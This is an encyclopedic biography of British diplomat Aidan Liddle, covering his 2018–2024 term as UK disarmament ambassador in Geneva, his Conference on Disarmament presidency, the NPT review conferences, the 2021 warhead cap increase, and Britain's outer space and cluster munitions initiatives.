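# Aidan Liddle: British diplomat and UK Ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, 2018–2024

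## Diplomatic career and the Geneva post

Aidan Liddle is a British diplomat who was the United Kingdom's Ambassador and Permanent Representative to the Conference on Disarmament from 2018 to 2024. The Conference is a 65-member body in Geneva set up to negotiate disarmament treaties. A permanent representative heads a country's standing delegation to an international body, and Liddle held the personal rank of ambassador. The government appointed him in July 2018, and he arrived in Geneva at the end of that month, according to his official biography on the British government's website, *Aidan Liddle*. In July 2024 the government appointed David Riley to succeed him, according to the date on its page for Riley, *David Riley OBE*.

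Liddle held the post for six years, longer than any other head of Britain's disarmament delegations in Geneva since 1962. His predecessors each stayed for roughly two to five years. No reliable source names a post that he has held since 2024.

### Before Geneva

After a Classics degree at Oxford, Liddle worked as desk officer for the Nordic countries at the government agency that tries to attract foreign companies to Britain. In 2003 he joined the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (since 2020 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, or FCDO). By 2005 he was in Brussels as attaché for consumer affairs at the UK's mission to the European Union. Britain held the EU's rotating presidency in the second half of that year, so it chaired most of the meetings at which member governments negotiated EU law.

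The biography gives no dates for the posts that followed, but it seems to list them with the latest first. If so, Liddle next went to Islamabad as head of press and public affairs at the British High Commission. He then held three jobs in London, first as Private Secretary to the Permanent Under Secretary, the ministry's most senior official, then as head of the Southern Africa Section, and then as deputy head of the EU Internal Department. His last post before Geneva was in Stockholm as Deputy Head of Mission, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat. According to *Peter Ruskin*, the government's biography of another diplomat, Ruskin started in the same job in 2018, so Liddle probably left Sweden that year or shortly before.

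Liddle's official biography lists no earlier disarmament post. His only previous posting to a multilateral body was in Brussels, where he worked on consumer protection. His deputy in Geneva, Simon Cleobury, took up his post the year before Liddle and was Deputy Disarmament Ambassador from 2017 to 2023, according to *Mr Simon Cleobury*, a staff page of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The page also lists Cleobury's earlier work as a corporate lawyer and on the Security Council at the UK's mission in New York. He now heads the Centre's work on arms control.

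### One title, several bodies

Liddle's job was much wider than the Conference on Disarmament named in his title. According to the biography on his author page, *Aidan Liddle*, on the Foreign Office's blog site, he handled "nuclear, biological and conventional disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation". Non-proliferation means efforts to stop weapons from spreading to more states. Chemical weapons also came up in his work, although they have their own organisation in The Hague.

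Liddle's work also covered treaties outside the Conference on Disarmament. He wrote on the FCDO's *Disarmament blog* (2019) that August was the month for two important sets of expert meetings, the first on the Biological Weapons Convention. In December 2020, he wrote on his blog page that he had spent much of a fortnight in virtual meetings of the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions. He also gave Britain's closing statement at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The post still involved such work after he left. Riley (2026), in *General Debate*, addressed the yearly conference of the Arms Trade Treaty on 24 August 2026 as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament.

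These bodies differ in membership and purpose, and above all in how they reach decisions.

| Body or treaty | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | Negotiates new disarmament treaties among 65 members in Geneva | Consensus, on procedure as well as substance |
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly | Debates disarmament and international security in New York each October; open to all 193 UN members | Vote, one per state |
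| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states and commits its parties to pursue disarmament; review conferences normally meet every five years | Consensus, by custom |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), 1980 | Bans or restricts particular conventional weapons through separate protocols; home of the talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus |
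| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Bans biological weapons; its parties meet in Geneva | Consensus, by custom |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Sets common standards for international transfers of conventional arms | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote |

Consensus in these meetings means that no member objects, so a single objection blocks a proposal. A state that dislikes a text but can live with it stays silent, and most of the bargaining goes into persuading the unhappiest delegation to do the same.

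The Conference grew out of earlier committees in Geneva and took its present form in 1979. UN News' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024) credits it and its forerunners with a key role in shaping the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. All of these date from the 1990s or earlier. Under the consensus rule, India was able to block the finished text of the test-ban treaty in the Conference. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

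The rule applies to the agenda as well as to treaties, so a single objection can block the programme of work that the Conference needs before it can negotiate anything. On 16 February 2018, five months before Liddle's arrival, members agreed to begin substantive work. GCSP's *The Conference on Disarmament Agrees to Start Working* (2018) counted two decades of failure to adopt a programme before then, although members had agreed on one in 2009 that never took effect. The GCSP judged that expectations among Geneva's disarmament specialists remained modest.

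The February agreement created five subsidiary bodies, smaller groups that each took a share of the agenda. Four of them finished the year with a report that every member accepted. The fifth, under a German chair, dealt with negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. It produced no report because members could not agree whether India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but have never joined the NPT, had any right to give such promises. Accepting the promises might look like accepting the arsenals. Liddle gave this explanation to a group of British parliamentarians on 21 January, evidently in 2019, at a meeting that the think tank BASIC (the British American Security Information Council) wrote up as *The United Kingdom's Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Diplomacy*.

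Outside the Conference, consensus is often more a habit than a legal requirement, so states can abandon it. Sarah Price, a senior Foreign Office official, told the same parliamentarians that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had just done so. In 2018, after chemical attacks in Syria, Malaysia and the English city of Salisbury, they voted to give the convention's inspectors in The Hague the power to say who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Britain wanted that result, but according to BASIC, Price was concerned that future changes would probably need votes too, and that each vote would give states a chance to frustrate progress.

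### Speaking for London

A British ambassador in any of these bodies speaks on instructions from ministers and officials in London, who set the policy. He can choose his arguments and when to make them, report what other delegations might accept, and advise a change of position, but he cannot agree to a text on Britain's behalf without London's approval. If he blocks consensus, he is stating the government's objection, which he may not share.

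Liddle's formal statements reflected positions set by the European Union and by British ministers. When he opened Britain's contribution to the First Committee's debate in 2019, in *UN General Assembly 74th session* (2019), he aligned the country with the EU's statement before asking to add remarks "in a national capacity". Britain was still an EU member, so he had to respect a common European line as well as his own government's. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, his *UK statement on Ukraine* to the Conference on Disarmament began from the position that Lord Ahmad, a Foreign Office minister, had set out there that Monday.

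Liddle brought some of his own style to his speeches. He opened his closing statement at the NPT conference, *Tenth Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, with a nod to its Argentinian president, recalling Jorge Luis Borges's advice to keep quiet unless one's words are better than silence. He said he could not guarantee that, "but I will at least be brief."

His blog posts are looser still, and they are the best record of how he saw the work when he was new to it. He wrote them in an official capacity, though, on a government site under his title, and he answered policy questions as "we". One reader, who worked on involving scientists in the Biological Weapons Convention, asked how a Chinese proposal for an international code of ethics would fare at the next meeting of the treaty's parties. Liddle replied that the UK found the idea interesting but thought such things were "better led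 by the scientific community, not imposed by governments". He was fairly blunt about the meeting itself, held just before Christmas 2018, writing that the parties had hardly engaged with the conclusions of that year's expert meetings, let alone endorsed them.

### A newcomer's view

Liddle published his first post, *Disarmament in Geneva*, on 11 October 2018, after sitting through one session of the Conference. In it, he mostly defended the Conference. He did not dispute that it negotiated no treaties and could not even agree on a programme of work, but he thought critics who complained about this missed the point.

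Liddle wrote that multilateral disarmament has moved in bursts, with openings in the late 1960s and early 1970s and again after the Cold War, and deadlock in between. In his view, negotiators cannot create an opening, because it depends on wider relations between states. While they wait, they can do technical work so that talks go quickly when the chance comes, and probe each other's positions for signs of movement. He favoured waiting in Geneva rather than going elsewhere because only the Conference brings together all the states that possess nuclear weapons, the "umbrella" states that rely on an ally's weapons for protection, the regional powers and the campaigners for abolition. He argued that only there could states negotiate measures "that bind everyone". He took the four agreed reports of 2018 as a sign of movement and called patience "a diplomatic virtue". He was still recommending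 patience to the parliamentarians in January.

Liddle's case is strongest on nuclear weapons. In 2017 a majority of the world's states, tired of waiting, negotiated a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations instead. No nuclear-armed state took part or is bound by the treaty, which is roughly the outcome Liddle was warning against.

It is weaker on conventional arms, and his own list of priorities shows why. Besides the Biological Weapons Convention, the NPT and the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, he named two treaties to which Britain would lend its expertise, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty. Neither was negotiated in the Conference. Governments that wanted a ban on land mines negotiated it among themselves in 1997, and the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked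 consensus. Some large military powers have joined neither treaty, but looking after both was part of his job.

If openings come only from outside the Conference, no length of deadlock can count against it, which makes the argument for patience hard to test. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the deadlock "not acceptable" when he addressed the Conference on 26 February 2024, in Liddle's last months there. Members were still meeting, and the Conference on Disarmament (2024) reported 42 formal plenary meetings and six informal ones in that year's session. Liddle also joined diplomats from Brazil, Australia and Pakistan on the panel of a public debate that the Geneva centre announced as *Revisiting Disarmament and Arms Control*. The organisers asked whether "the all-pervasive rule of consensus" was the problem. His 2018 post offers most of an answer, implying that the rule exposes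 the disagreement rather than causing it. Agreement is hard even on texts with no legal force, he wrote, because many countries see their basic security at stake, while for others nuclear disarmament is the most urgent issue and championing it is part of their political identity.

In 2018 Liddle went from Geneva to New York for four weeks of the First Committee, which he described in a post of 9 November, *Disarmament Blog* (2018). He found it a strange quirk that many countries staff the committee from Geneva, and some of his colleagues had attended a dozen or more sessions. States spend the first half of the month setting out their views, which in 2018 took more than 70 hours over 24 meetings. In the second half they vote on drafts, 68 of them that year. The sponsors of each draft hold informal talks beforehand to collect votes, and delegations trade information in the corridors and coffee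 bars.

Liddle liked that every country on the committee had one vote and the same speaking time, whatever its size. He admitted that it was hard to keep track of so much at once, and to deal with subjects such as cyber security that Geneva's disarmament diplomats seldom handle. He also thought the committee "more political than Geneva". Rights of reply, the short rebuttals that states may make after a speech, were sometimes bad-tempered, and he called some of Syria's accusations "extremely distasteful". Two initiatives struck him as more political moves than honest attempts to make progress: a Russian draft on the behaviour of states in cyberspace, and an Arab League proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

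That is a British official's judgement of other governments' motives, so it should be treated with some caution. But both initiatives passed in New York, where states that disliked them could only vote against them and lose. A single objection would have blocked either one in the Conference on Disarmament. Such resolutions are not binding, though Liddle conceded that they carry "some political weight", and some, including these two, start new work.

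Liddle came home encouraged by one agreement among the nuclear powers. In private talks, Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China had agreed on joint statements reaffirming their commitment to the NPT and to opening talks on a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would ban the production of material for nuclear weapons. The natural place for those talks was the Conference on Disarmament, where Britain was due to take the presidency in February 2019.

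## Presiding over the Conference on Disarmament and nuclear diplomacy

### Four weeks in the chair

The presidency of the Conference on Disarmament rotates among its members in English alphabetical order. Each president serves four working weeks of a 24-week session, so six countries preside each year and a member waits about eleven years for its next turn. Britain had last presided in 2008. Liddle chaired his first meeting on 19 February 2019, taking over from Ukraine.

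The president of the Conference has little power under its rules of procedure (Conference on Disarmament, 2003). The president drafts the programme of work and the annual report, but members must adopt both by consensus. The president also represents the Conference in its dealings with governments and the General Assembly, but cannot set up a working group, fix its mandate or call a special session without members' agreement. Any member may raise any relevant subject at a plenary meeting.

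Ukraine had just failed to win agreement on a programme of work. Liddle wrote on the FCDO blog that consensus on which negotiations to launch was out of reach, so he chose a more modest goal, reviving the subsidiary bodies of 2018. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds First Plenary Under the Presidency* (2019), he proposed four of them, on nuclear disarmament, fissile material, an arms race in outer space and negative security assurances. They would have ten meetings, up from seven the year before. He also wanted two special coordinators, one to study how new technologies affected the agenda and the other to consult members on the Conference's working methods and on admitting new members.

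The first reactions were mostly friendly. Russia praised his "business-like approach" and saved its comments for an informal meeting. Cuba called the subsidiary bodies an acceptable way out. Iran was less enthusiastic because it wanted a mandate to negotiate on every core issue.

Liddle circulated a second revised draft on 11 March. The next day he told members that it was a procedural decision, not a treaty, and only obliged them to continue the previous year's dialogue, according to UN Geneva (2019). Still, the draft raised the prospect of treaties. Its mandates, listed in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Conference on Disarmament fails to re-establish subsidiary bodies* (2019), directed each of the four subsidiary bodies to examine "options for negotiations". Governments wary of where the talks might lead therefore had reason to read the wording closely.

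Liddle sought a decision on 14 March, at the last meeting he would chair. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Last Plenary Under the Presidency* (2019) describes a day spent mostly on procedure. Liddle began by reading out several amendments, which he considered technical. Syria and Venezuela called them substantive and said they needed instructions from their capitals, so he suspended the meeting until the afternoon. Russia then complained that he had not let it speak in the morning and that one amendment added a reference to a legally binding instrument. Cuba objected that the text existed only in English. South Africa thought the requests for more time were justified. The United States replied that a core group of members had no interest in moving forward, however much time they had. Liddle concluded that at least seven delegations could not join a consensus, and the draft lapsed.

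Liddle gave his own account on the FCDO blog on 22 March, after the United States had taken the chair. He named six countries that had refused: Russia, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela, Iran and Turkey. He had counted seven in the meeting and did not explain the difference, though South Africa may have been the seventh. He wrote that some of the six feared the coordinator on membership and working methods could be used to "politicise" the Conference, and that he had failed to reassure them. The fear came after members had quarrelled over Syria's right to preside in 2018, and with Venezuela due to preside later in 2019. Venezuela told the meeting that it could accept a review of membership as long as nobody used it to exclude states.

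Liddle criticized Russia most harshly. He thought it wanted the Conference to resume work only on its own terms, with outer space and chemical and biological terrorism given the same status as the whole nuclear agenda. Russia did press both subjects, according to the UN summary. But Liddle's claim that these priorities had "no support from any other delegation" is probably overstated, since China co-sponsored the space proposal that Russia wanted to negotiate.

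Russia also asked for a separate subsidiary body on the last three agenda items, as in 2018. The Conference agreed to that structure on 14 June 2024, weeks before Liddle's successor was appointed, in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An earlier concession might have removed one objection in 2019, but it would not have settled the dispute over the coordinators. Three other presidents in 2019, Ukraine, Venezuela and Vietnam, also proposed programmes of work that failed, according to the yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

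### Defending a deadlocked Conference

When the 2019 session closed in September, Liddle wrote on the FCDO blog that it was difficult to feel anything but disappointed. He thought the programme of work was itself part of the problem, and recommended a Dutch paper on its history. The programme had begun as a simple planning tool, as it still is in other bodies. Over the years members had added mandates for the discussions to come, so they now have to settle the hardest question, what to negotiate and on what terms, before they can start work on anything.

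The conference's members have different priorities. Many states without nuclear weapons put nuclear disarmament first. Britain and its allies want a ban on producing fissile material. Pakistan fears that such a ban would lock in India's larger stocks, and stopped the 2009 programme of work from taking effect. Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States has resisted. Governments block one another's priorities to protect their own, which the consensus rule allows any of them to do.

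Members also block decisions on small matters. At the start of the 2021 session, Iran and Turkey blocked other countries' applications to observe. Liddle (2021) said in *Conference on Disarmament 2021 Session* that this left his delegation "under no illusions" about how hard consensus would be, even on technical points.

Liddle made his fullest defence of the Conference in July 2020, when it resumed after a 122-day break during the pandemic. In a post on the FCDO blog, he asked whether anyone had missed it. He acknowledged that it had launched no new negotiation since finishing the test-ban treaty in 1996, and that governments had negotiated every later disarmament treaty elsewhere. But he argued that "if the CD didn't exist, we'd have to invent it". He had earlier pointed out that all the nuclear-armed states belong to it, and he added that consensus assures them that nobody can outvote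 them on their security. He doubted that governments could agree on a better body today.

As an example of the groundwork he had been recommending since 2018, he cited the work diplomats in Geneva did in the 1970s and 1980s on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, which looked far-fetched at the time. When the politics changed, the Conference needed only two years to conclude the formal negotiations. He also argued that because the Conference sits for 24 weeks a year, governments keep disarmament diplomats in Geneva, who also look after the treaties on biological and conventional weapons.

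Liddle had suggested three topics for similar groundwork in his January briefing to British parliamentarians: a fissile material treaty, negative security assurances and how to manage a world without nuclear weapons. BASIC's account gives no year, but the briefing must have taken place in 2019, because he spoke of 2018 as past and of Britain's presidency as still to come.

The test ban treaty supports the case for preparation but not for consensus, because the General Assembly had to rescue the text after India objected, and the treaty has still not entered into force. Preparation also needs working groups that meet regularly. The Conference had them in 2018, in 2022 and from June 2024, but Liddle could not get them in 2019. The point about people is stronger, although the other treaties would bring some of those diplomats to Geneva anyway. States outside the Conference have not lost interest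 in it, and UNODA counted a record 50 that asked to observe the 2019 session.

Liddle wanted the Conference's members to do technical work and perhaps negotiate measures short of treaties. He argued that those who insisted it could only negotiate treaties were undermining the mandate they claimed to protect.

### The five nuclear states and Britain's warheads

Liddle also worked in the P5, a smaller group of the five recognised nuclear powers, which had fewer procedural obstacles. The P5 have held their own conferences since Britain convened the first in 2009. In January 2019 they met in Beijing, for the first time at that level since 2016. Liddle reported on the FCDO blog that they had discussed their nuclear doctrines in depth, meaning how and when each might use its weapons, to avoid misunderstanding.

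An unimpressed reader asked why Britain was doing nothing to save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 US-Russian agreement that was then collapsing. Liddle replied that Russia was in breach of the treaty and only Russia could save it, and that Britain was not even a party to it.

Britain coordinated the group from May 2019. In October Liddle told the First Committee about its five areas of work: nuclear doctrines, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South-East Asia, a shared glossary of nuclear terms, peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and a fissile material treaty, on which experts had just met in Paris. The five met at Lancaster House in London in February 2020, and almost 80 people from outside government joined them for an afternoon. Liddle wrote on the FCDO blog that the five had agreed to publish the second part of the glossary, present national reports to the coming NPT review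 conference and hold a joint event there on peaceful uses.

This work was meant to make the five arsenals easier to understand, which has some value when governments are changing their plans, but it did not remove any warheads. By Liddle's count, four of the five states had revised their doctrines by August 2022. The five continued to meet after the break with Russia over Ukraine, gathering in Geneva and Dubai in 2024, according to statements collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026).

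Britain's case for gradual disarmament rests on the NPT, which Liddle called "the only credible pathway" on the FCDO blog in 2022. In this view, the nuclear powers should move gradually through a working test ban, an end to fissile material production and reliable ways to verify that weapons are gone, with each step leaving every country as safe as before. Liddle told the parliamentarians that disarmament must not make conventional war more likely, though he recognised that many states without nuclear weapons found the pace frustrating. Britain's best evidence of good faith was its record of reductions since the Cold War.

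The government damaged that record on 16 March 2021, when it published its Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy. It raised the ceiling on Britain's warheads from 225 to 260, abandoning a plan to lower it to 180 by the mid-2020s. It also said it would stop publishing the number of warheads in operational use, and it widened the circumstances in which it might reconsider its negative security assurances.

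Three days later, Liddle (2021), in *The Integrated Review and Disarmament*, presented the change as an adjustment within a constant policy. He wrote that Britain still kept the minimum needed for a credible deterrent, but that technology and doctrine elsewhere had raised that minimum. He called the new figure "a ceiling, not a target" and the changes "fully compatible" with the NPT. He put the increase at about 15 per cent, while Reif and Bugos (2021), in *UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*, put it at more than 40 per cent.

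Both percentages are right. Liddle compared 260 with the old ceiling of 225, while Reif and Bugos compared it with the promised 180. The size of the stockpile is secret, but the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* estimated that it had never dropped below 225. If so, Liddle's percentage is closer to the possible growth in actual weapons. The larger percentage measures how far Britain had moved from its promise, which mattered more to other NPT members.

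The Arms Control Association's *New UK Defense Strategy A Troubling Step Back on Nuclear Policy* (2021) called the reversal "needless and alarming". British Pugwash (2021), a scientists' group, called both the higher ceiling and the new secrecy "retrograde". John Gower, who had worked on nuclear policy in Whitehall for over six years, was a more sympathetic critic. In BASIC's *Hubris, Hypocrisy or Hedge?* he accepted that growing risks were the main reason for the decision and that a deterrent has to stay credible. But he thought the secrecy would lead adversaries to assume the worst, and he opposed using nuclear threats to deter cyber attacks and other new dangers. Gower wrote that Liddle had his facts right, but that most NPT members would still see a step backwards and the ambassador's job had become "significantly more challenging".

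Liddle's legal claim is defensible, because the treaty obliges its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith but sets no limit on warheads. The political commitments are harder to dismiss. At the 2010 review conference, the nuclear powers promised further efforts to reduce their arsenals and to be more open about them. Liddle himself said in 2022 that the 2010 commitments "remain valid".

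### Ukraine and the 2022 review conference

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov addressed the Conference on Disarmament by video, and diplomats walked out. Liddle wrote on the FCDO blog that Lavrov spoke to "an almost empty room" while those who had left rallied outside with their Ukrainian colleagues.

Two days later, Liddle told the Conference that when one member invades another, "we cannot stay silent". He rejected Lavrov's claim that Ukraine was seeking nuclear weapons. He said Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and that Russia had now broken its own. He argued that the war made arms control more urgent, called for immediate negotiations on a fissile material treaty, and asked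 the other nuclear powers to stand by a joint statement on preventing nuclear war that their leaders had issued in January.

Russia objected to the meeting, arguing that the president had called it without an agenda item and without consulting every member. Relying on past practice, the president let the speeches go ahead, and the Russian delegation left, according to UN Geneva's *At Plenary Meeting of the Conference on Disarmament, Speakers Address Situation* (2022). Both sides had some support in the rules, under which plenary meetings are supposed to follow an agreed schedule but members may raise any relevant subject. China stayed but said the Conference was not the place to deal with Ukraine. Later that month, Russia wanted the meeting's findings declared invalid (UN Geneva, 2022).

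Most of the speakers on 3 March condemned the invasion, and Liddle wrote that his Russian counterparts could not doubt "the depth of their isolation". The General Assembly had condemned the invasion by vote the day before, but the Conference adopts decisions by consensus, so Russia could block any of them despite its isolation.

The NPT review conference faced the same problem that summer. It was due to meet in the spring of 2020, but the pandemic delayed it several times. The last delay came a week before delegates were due to travel to New York for a January 2022 opening, as Liddle noted on the FCDO blog. The conference opened on 1 August and ran for four weeks. On the last day, Russia objected to paragraph 34 of the final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022). *NPT Review Conference ends without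 agreement* (2022), from the campaign newsletter Unfold Zero, traced the objection mainly to criticism of military activity at nuclear power plants, including Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied.

In his closing statement, Liddle blamed "one delegation" for the failure. He said that Britain had been ready to accept the text and that perhaps it was inevitable that Russia would not, even though the draft referred to the war only indirectly. He stressed that earlier commitments still stood and listed work that could continue without an agreed text. Britain would study with Norway how to make disarmament irreversible, join a new working group on improving the review process, and set up a dialogue with the United States and 30 other partners on access to peaceful nuclear technology.

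Liddle also conceded that many delegations were disappointed by what the text left out. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, gives this discontent more weight in *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022). It describes Russia's objection as "only part of the story" because deep rifts over disarmament had divided the conference from the start. The previous review conference, in 2015, supports that reading, since it also ended without an agreed document. Britain was one of three states that refused the 2015 text, in a dispute over a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

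The Conference on Disarmament still reached some decisions by consensus after the invasion. It adopted its annual report in September 2022 and agreed on the new subsidiary bodies in 2024, but those decisions required no state to give anything up. The NPT's members had a harder task at their 2026 review conference, which was stymied by disputes (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

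## Two British initiatives: outer space and cluster munitions

The most ambitious British initiative of Liddle's years in Geneva was a resolution on security in outer space. Britain took it to the General Assembly, where Russia had no veto. Liddle also presided over the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Russia has never joined. He could make progress on both without Russia's agreement, though neither the resolution nor the convention could bind Russia.

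### Rules on conduct or a ban on weapons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, but not conventional weapons. Diplomats have discussed that gap since the 1980s under the heading "prevention of an arms race in outer space". Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space, and presented their latest draft in 2014. The European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which failed in 2015 after several governments opposed it. In 2019 a UN group of experts on a binding treaty ended without agreement. That autumn more than 30 countries suggested to the First Committee that states discuss behaviour in space instead of weapons. Liddle (2022), in *Disarmament*, described this suggestion as the start of the British initiative.

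Liddle gave his fullest explanation of the idea at an online event in December 2020, transcribed in Secure World Foundation's *Reducing Space Threats* (2020). Traditional arms control defines a weapon, limits it and then verifies the limit. He argued that this does not work in space because so many objects have both civilian and military uses. The University of Surrey, for example, had been developing satellites with a harpoon or grappling arm to remove debris, and these could also knock a military satellite out of position. Nobody can yet tell from the ground what an object in orbit can do, and he saw no prospect of governments letting foreign inspectors examine satellites before launch. "We certainly wouldn't do that," he said. But governments can track how a satellite moves, so they could check a rule about, for example, how closely it may approach another country's satellite.

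Liddle also complained that the Russian-Chinese draft largely ignored threats from Earth, such as missiles, lasers, jamming and cyber attacks on ground stations. This is mostly fair. The draft would forbid a missile attack on a satellite, since its full title, as cited by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, includes "the threat or use of force against outer space objects". But it would not stop a country from building or testing such a missile. Russia, China, the United States and India have all shown they can destroy satellites with missiles, according to the Arms Control Association.

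Rules on conduct have verification problems too. Governments can see a satellite manoeuvre or a missile strike, but they may struggle to prove who jammed a signal or hacked a ground station. Some states also objected during the negotiations that "responsible behaviour" is subjective. Liddle accepted this but thought it was a reason to have the discussion. He said that if a rival parks an unknown object beside a country's satellite, that country will react to what it fears the object might do, which may start an escalation. One reader of his FCDO blog joked that the purpose of the consultation was to avoid proposing "any actual arms control".

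### Resolution 75/36

Liddle listed four ideas behind the resolution in FCDO's *Responsible behaviours in outer space* (2021):

- The talks should cover every threat that states pose to space systems, and leave the natural hazards of space to the UN's civilian space committee in Vienna.
- They should treat satellites, ground stations and the data links between them as one system.
- They should focus on behaviour, which might break the deadlock over weapons.
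- Every state should have a say, because almost all of them rely on satellites even if they own none.

Britain prepared for the resolution with regional conferences run by Wilton Park, the Foreign Office's conference centre. Liddle presented the draft to other delegations in Geneva on 26 August 2020. Over the next two months, British diplomats consulted governments individually, in small groups and in meetings open to all, and adjusted the text. The pandemic prevented most of the usual in-person bargaining, and Liddle joked on the FCDO blog that launching a new resolution in those conditions was "positively courageous". He credited his team with much of the work.

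The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 75/36 on 7 December 2020, by 164 votes to 12 with six abstentions. Liddle told the Secure World Foundation event that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had voted against it, and that India and Israel had abstained. He said his team had worked hard to persuade Russia, China and India, but "obviously, it wasn't enough this time around".

The Assembly's resolution asked governments to study the threats, describe which actions they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening, and send their views to the UN Secretary-General for a report. It contained no rules for space, which probably made it easier to support. Asked about deadlines for compliance, Liddle replied that "at the moment there's nothing to comply with", according to Space Court Foundation's *Reducing Space Threats*. Only 29 states and the European Union sent views by the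 following spring, far fewer than had voted for the resolution. Many of them wanted limits on anti-satellite missiles that create debris. The UK's foreign, defence and business ministries and the UK Space Agency prepared the British submission jointly, as Liddle described in FCDO's *Next Steps on Responsible Behaviours in Outer Space* (2021).

### The working group and its successors

Britain returned to the First Committee in 2021 with a proposal for an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. The vote was 163 to 8 with nine abstentions, according to the European Space Policy Institute's *Executive Brief No. 54*. The group was to recommend possible norms of responsible behaviour. It had to work by consensus, so Russia, which had lost the votes in New York, could veto the result.

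The first substantive session, chaired by Hellmut Lagos of Chile, opened in Geneva on 9 May 2022 and dealt with existing law. Experts briefed delegates each morning, and governments debated in the afternoon. Liddle reported broad agreement that the UN Charter and international humanitarian law apply in space, though governments interpreted some concepts differently. In September they discussed current and future threats. At the third session they turned to possible norms and how these might contribute to a binding treaty, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*.

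Russia and China still wanted their treaty. Liddle replied that supporting the British approach "doesn't mean giving up supporting proposals for legally binding treaties". In his view, norms grow out of behaviour that states already accept, and states can later write those norms down as rules or a treaty. Britain, which also opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, conceded little by saying this. It had left open the possibility of a treaty, but Liddle had already argued that nobody could verify the one Russia and China were proposing.

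The group's fourth and last session ended on 1 September 2023 without an agreed report, mainly because Russia objected. Governments had made more progress outside the group. In *Strengthening the non-proliferation and disarmament system against growing global instability*, Liddle (2022) announced in October 2022 that Britain would not carry out destructive tests of Earth-launched anti-satellite missiles. This was the kind of rule on conduct he had been recommending, and other countries can detect a breach from the debris. But the United States had started the pledge that April, and ministers in London decided to join it. Russia and China stayed out.

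Britain brought a follow-up resolution to the First Committee that autumn, after the group had failed. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 9 with five abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it in December with four abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023). Its individual paragraphs had less support, and 32 states abstained on one of them in committee. The resolution set up a new working group, and a rival resolution backed by Russia set up another to work towards a treaty.

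In December 2024, after Liddle had left Geneva, the Assembly replaced both with a single group that is to meet twice a year until 2028, according to UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race in outer space*. The new group may consider norms as well as treaties. Its first session, in April 2025, stalled over the old disputes, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025). Jessica West, a researcher who had questioned Liddle at the 2020 event, saw "only cautious progress" at the second session that July.

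The third session took place in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026. The Philippines argued there for protecting the satellite services that civilians rely on and for restraint in activities that might cause interference, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026). Both arguments are about conduct, which gives some support to Liddle's claim in 2021 that the British ideas had become "a mainstream part of the debate". The group has until 2028 to turn them into recommendations.

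### The cluster munitions presidency

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill people decades later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons and requires its members to clear contaminated land and help victims.

Britain joined the convention, but the campaign group Article 36 criticised Britain in *Refusal to condemn cluster munition use undermines UK claims to leadership* (2015) for declining to condemn all use of the weapons. By September 2021 Britain had accepted wording that did so. At a review conference that month, members condemned any use "by any actor" and confirmed Liddle as president of their next annual meeting.

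He took over the presidency on 22 September 2021 and announced three priorities on the FCDO blog: to bring more countries into the convention, find new sources of money for clearance, and keep the convention's machinery running smoothly. These were also the British government's priorities. The government had told Parliament in July that it was preparing an action plan for the presidency.

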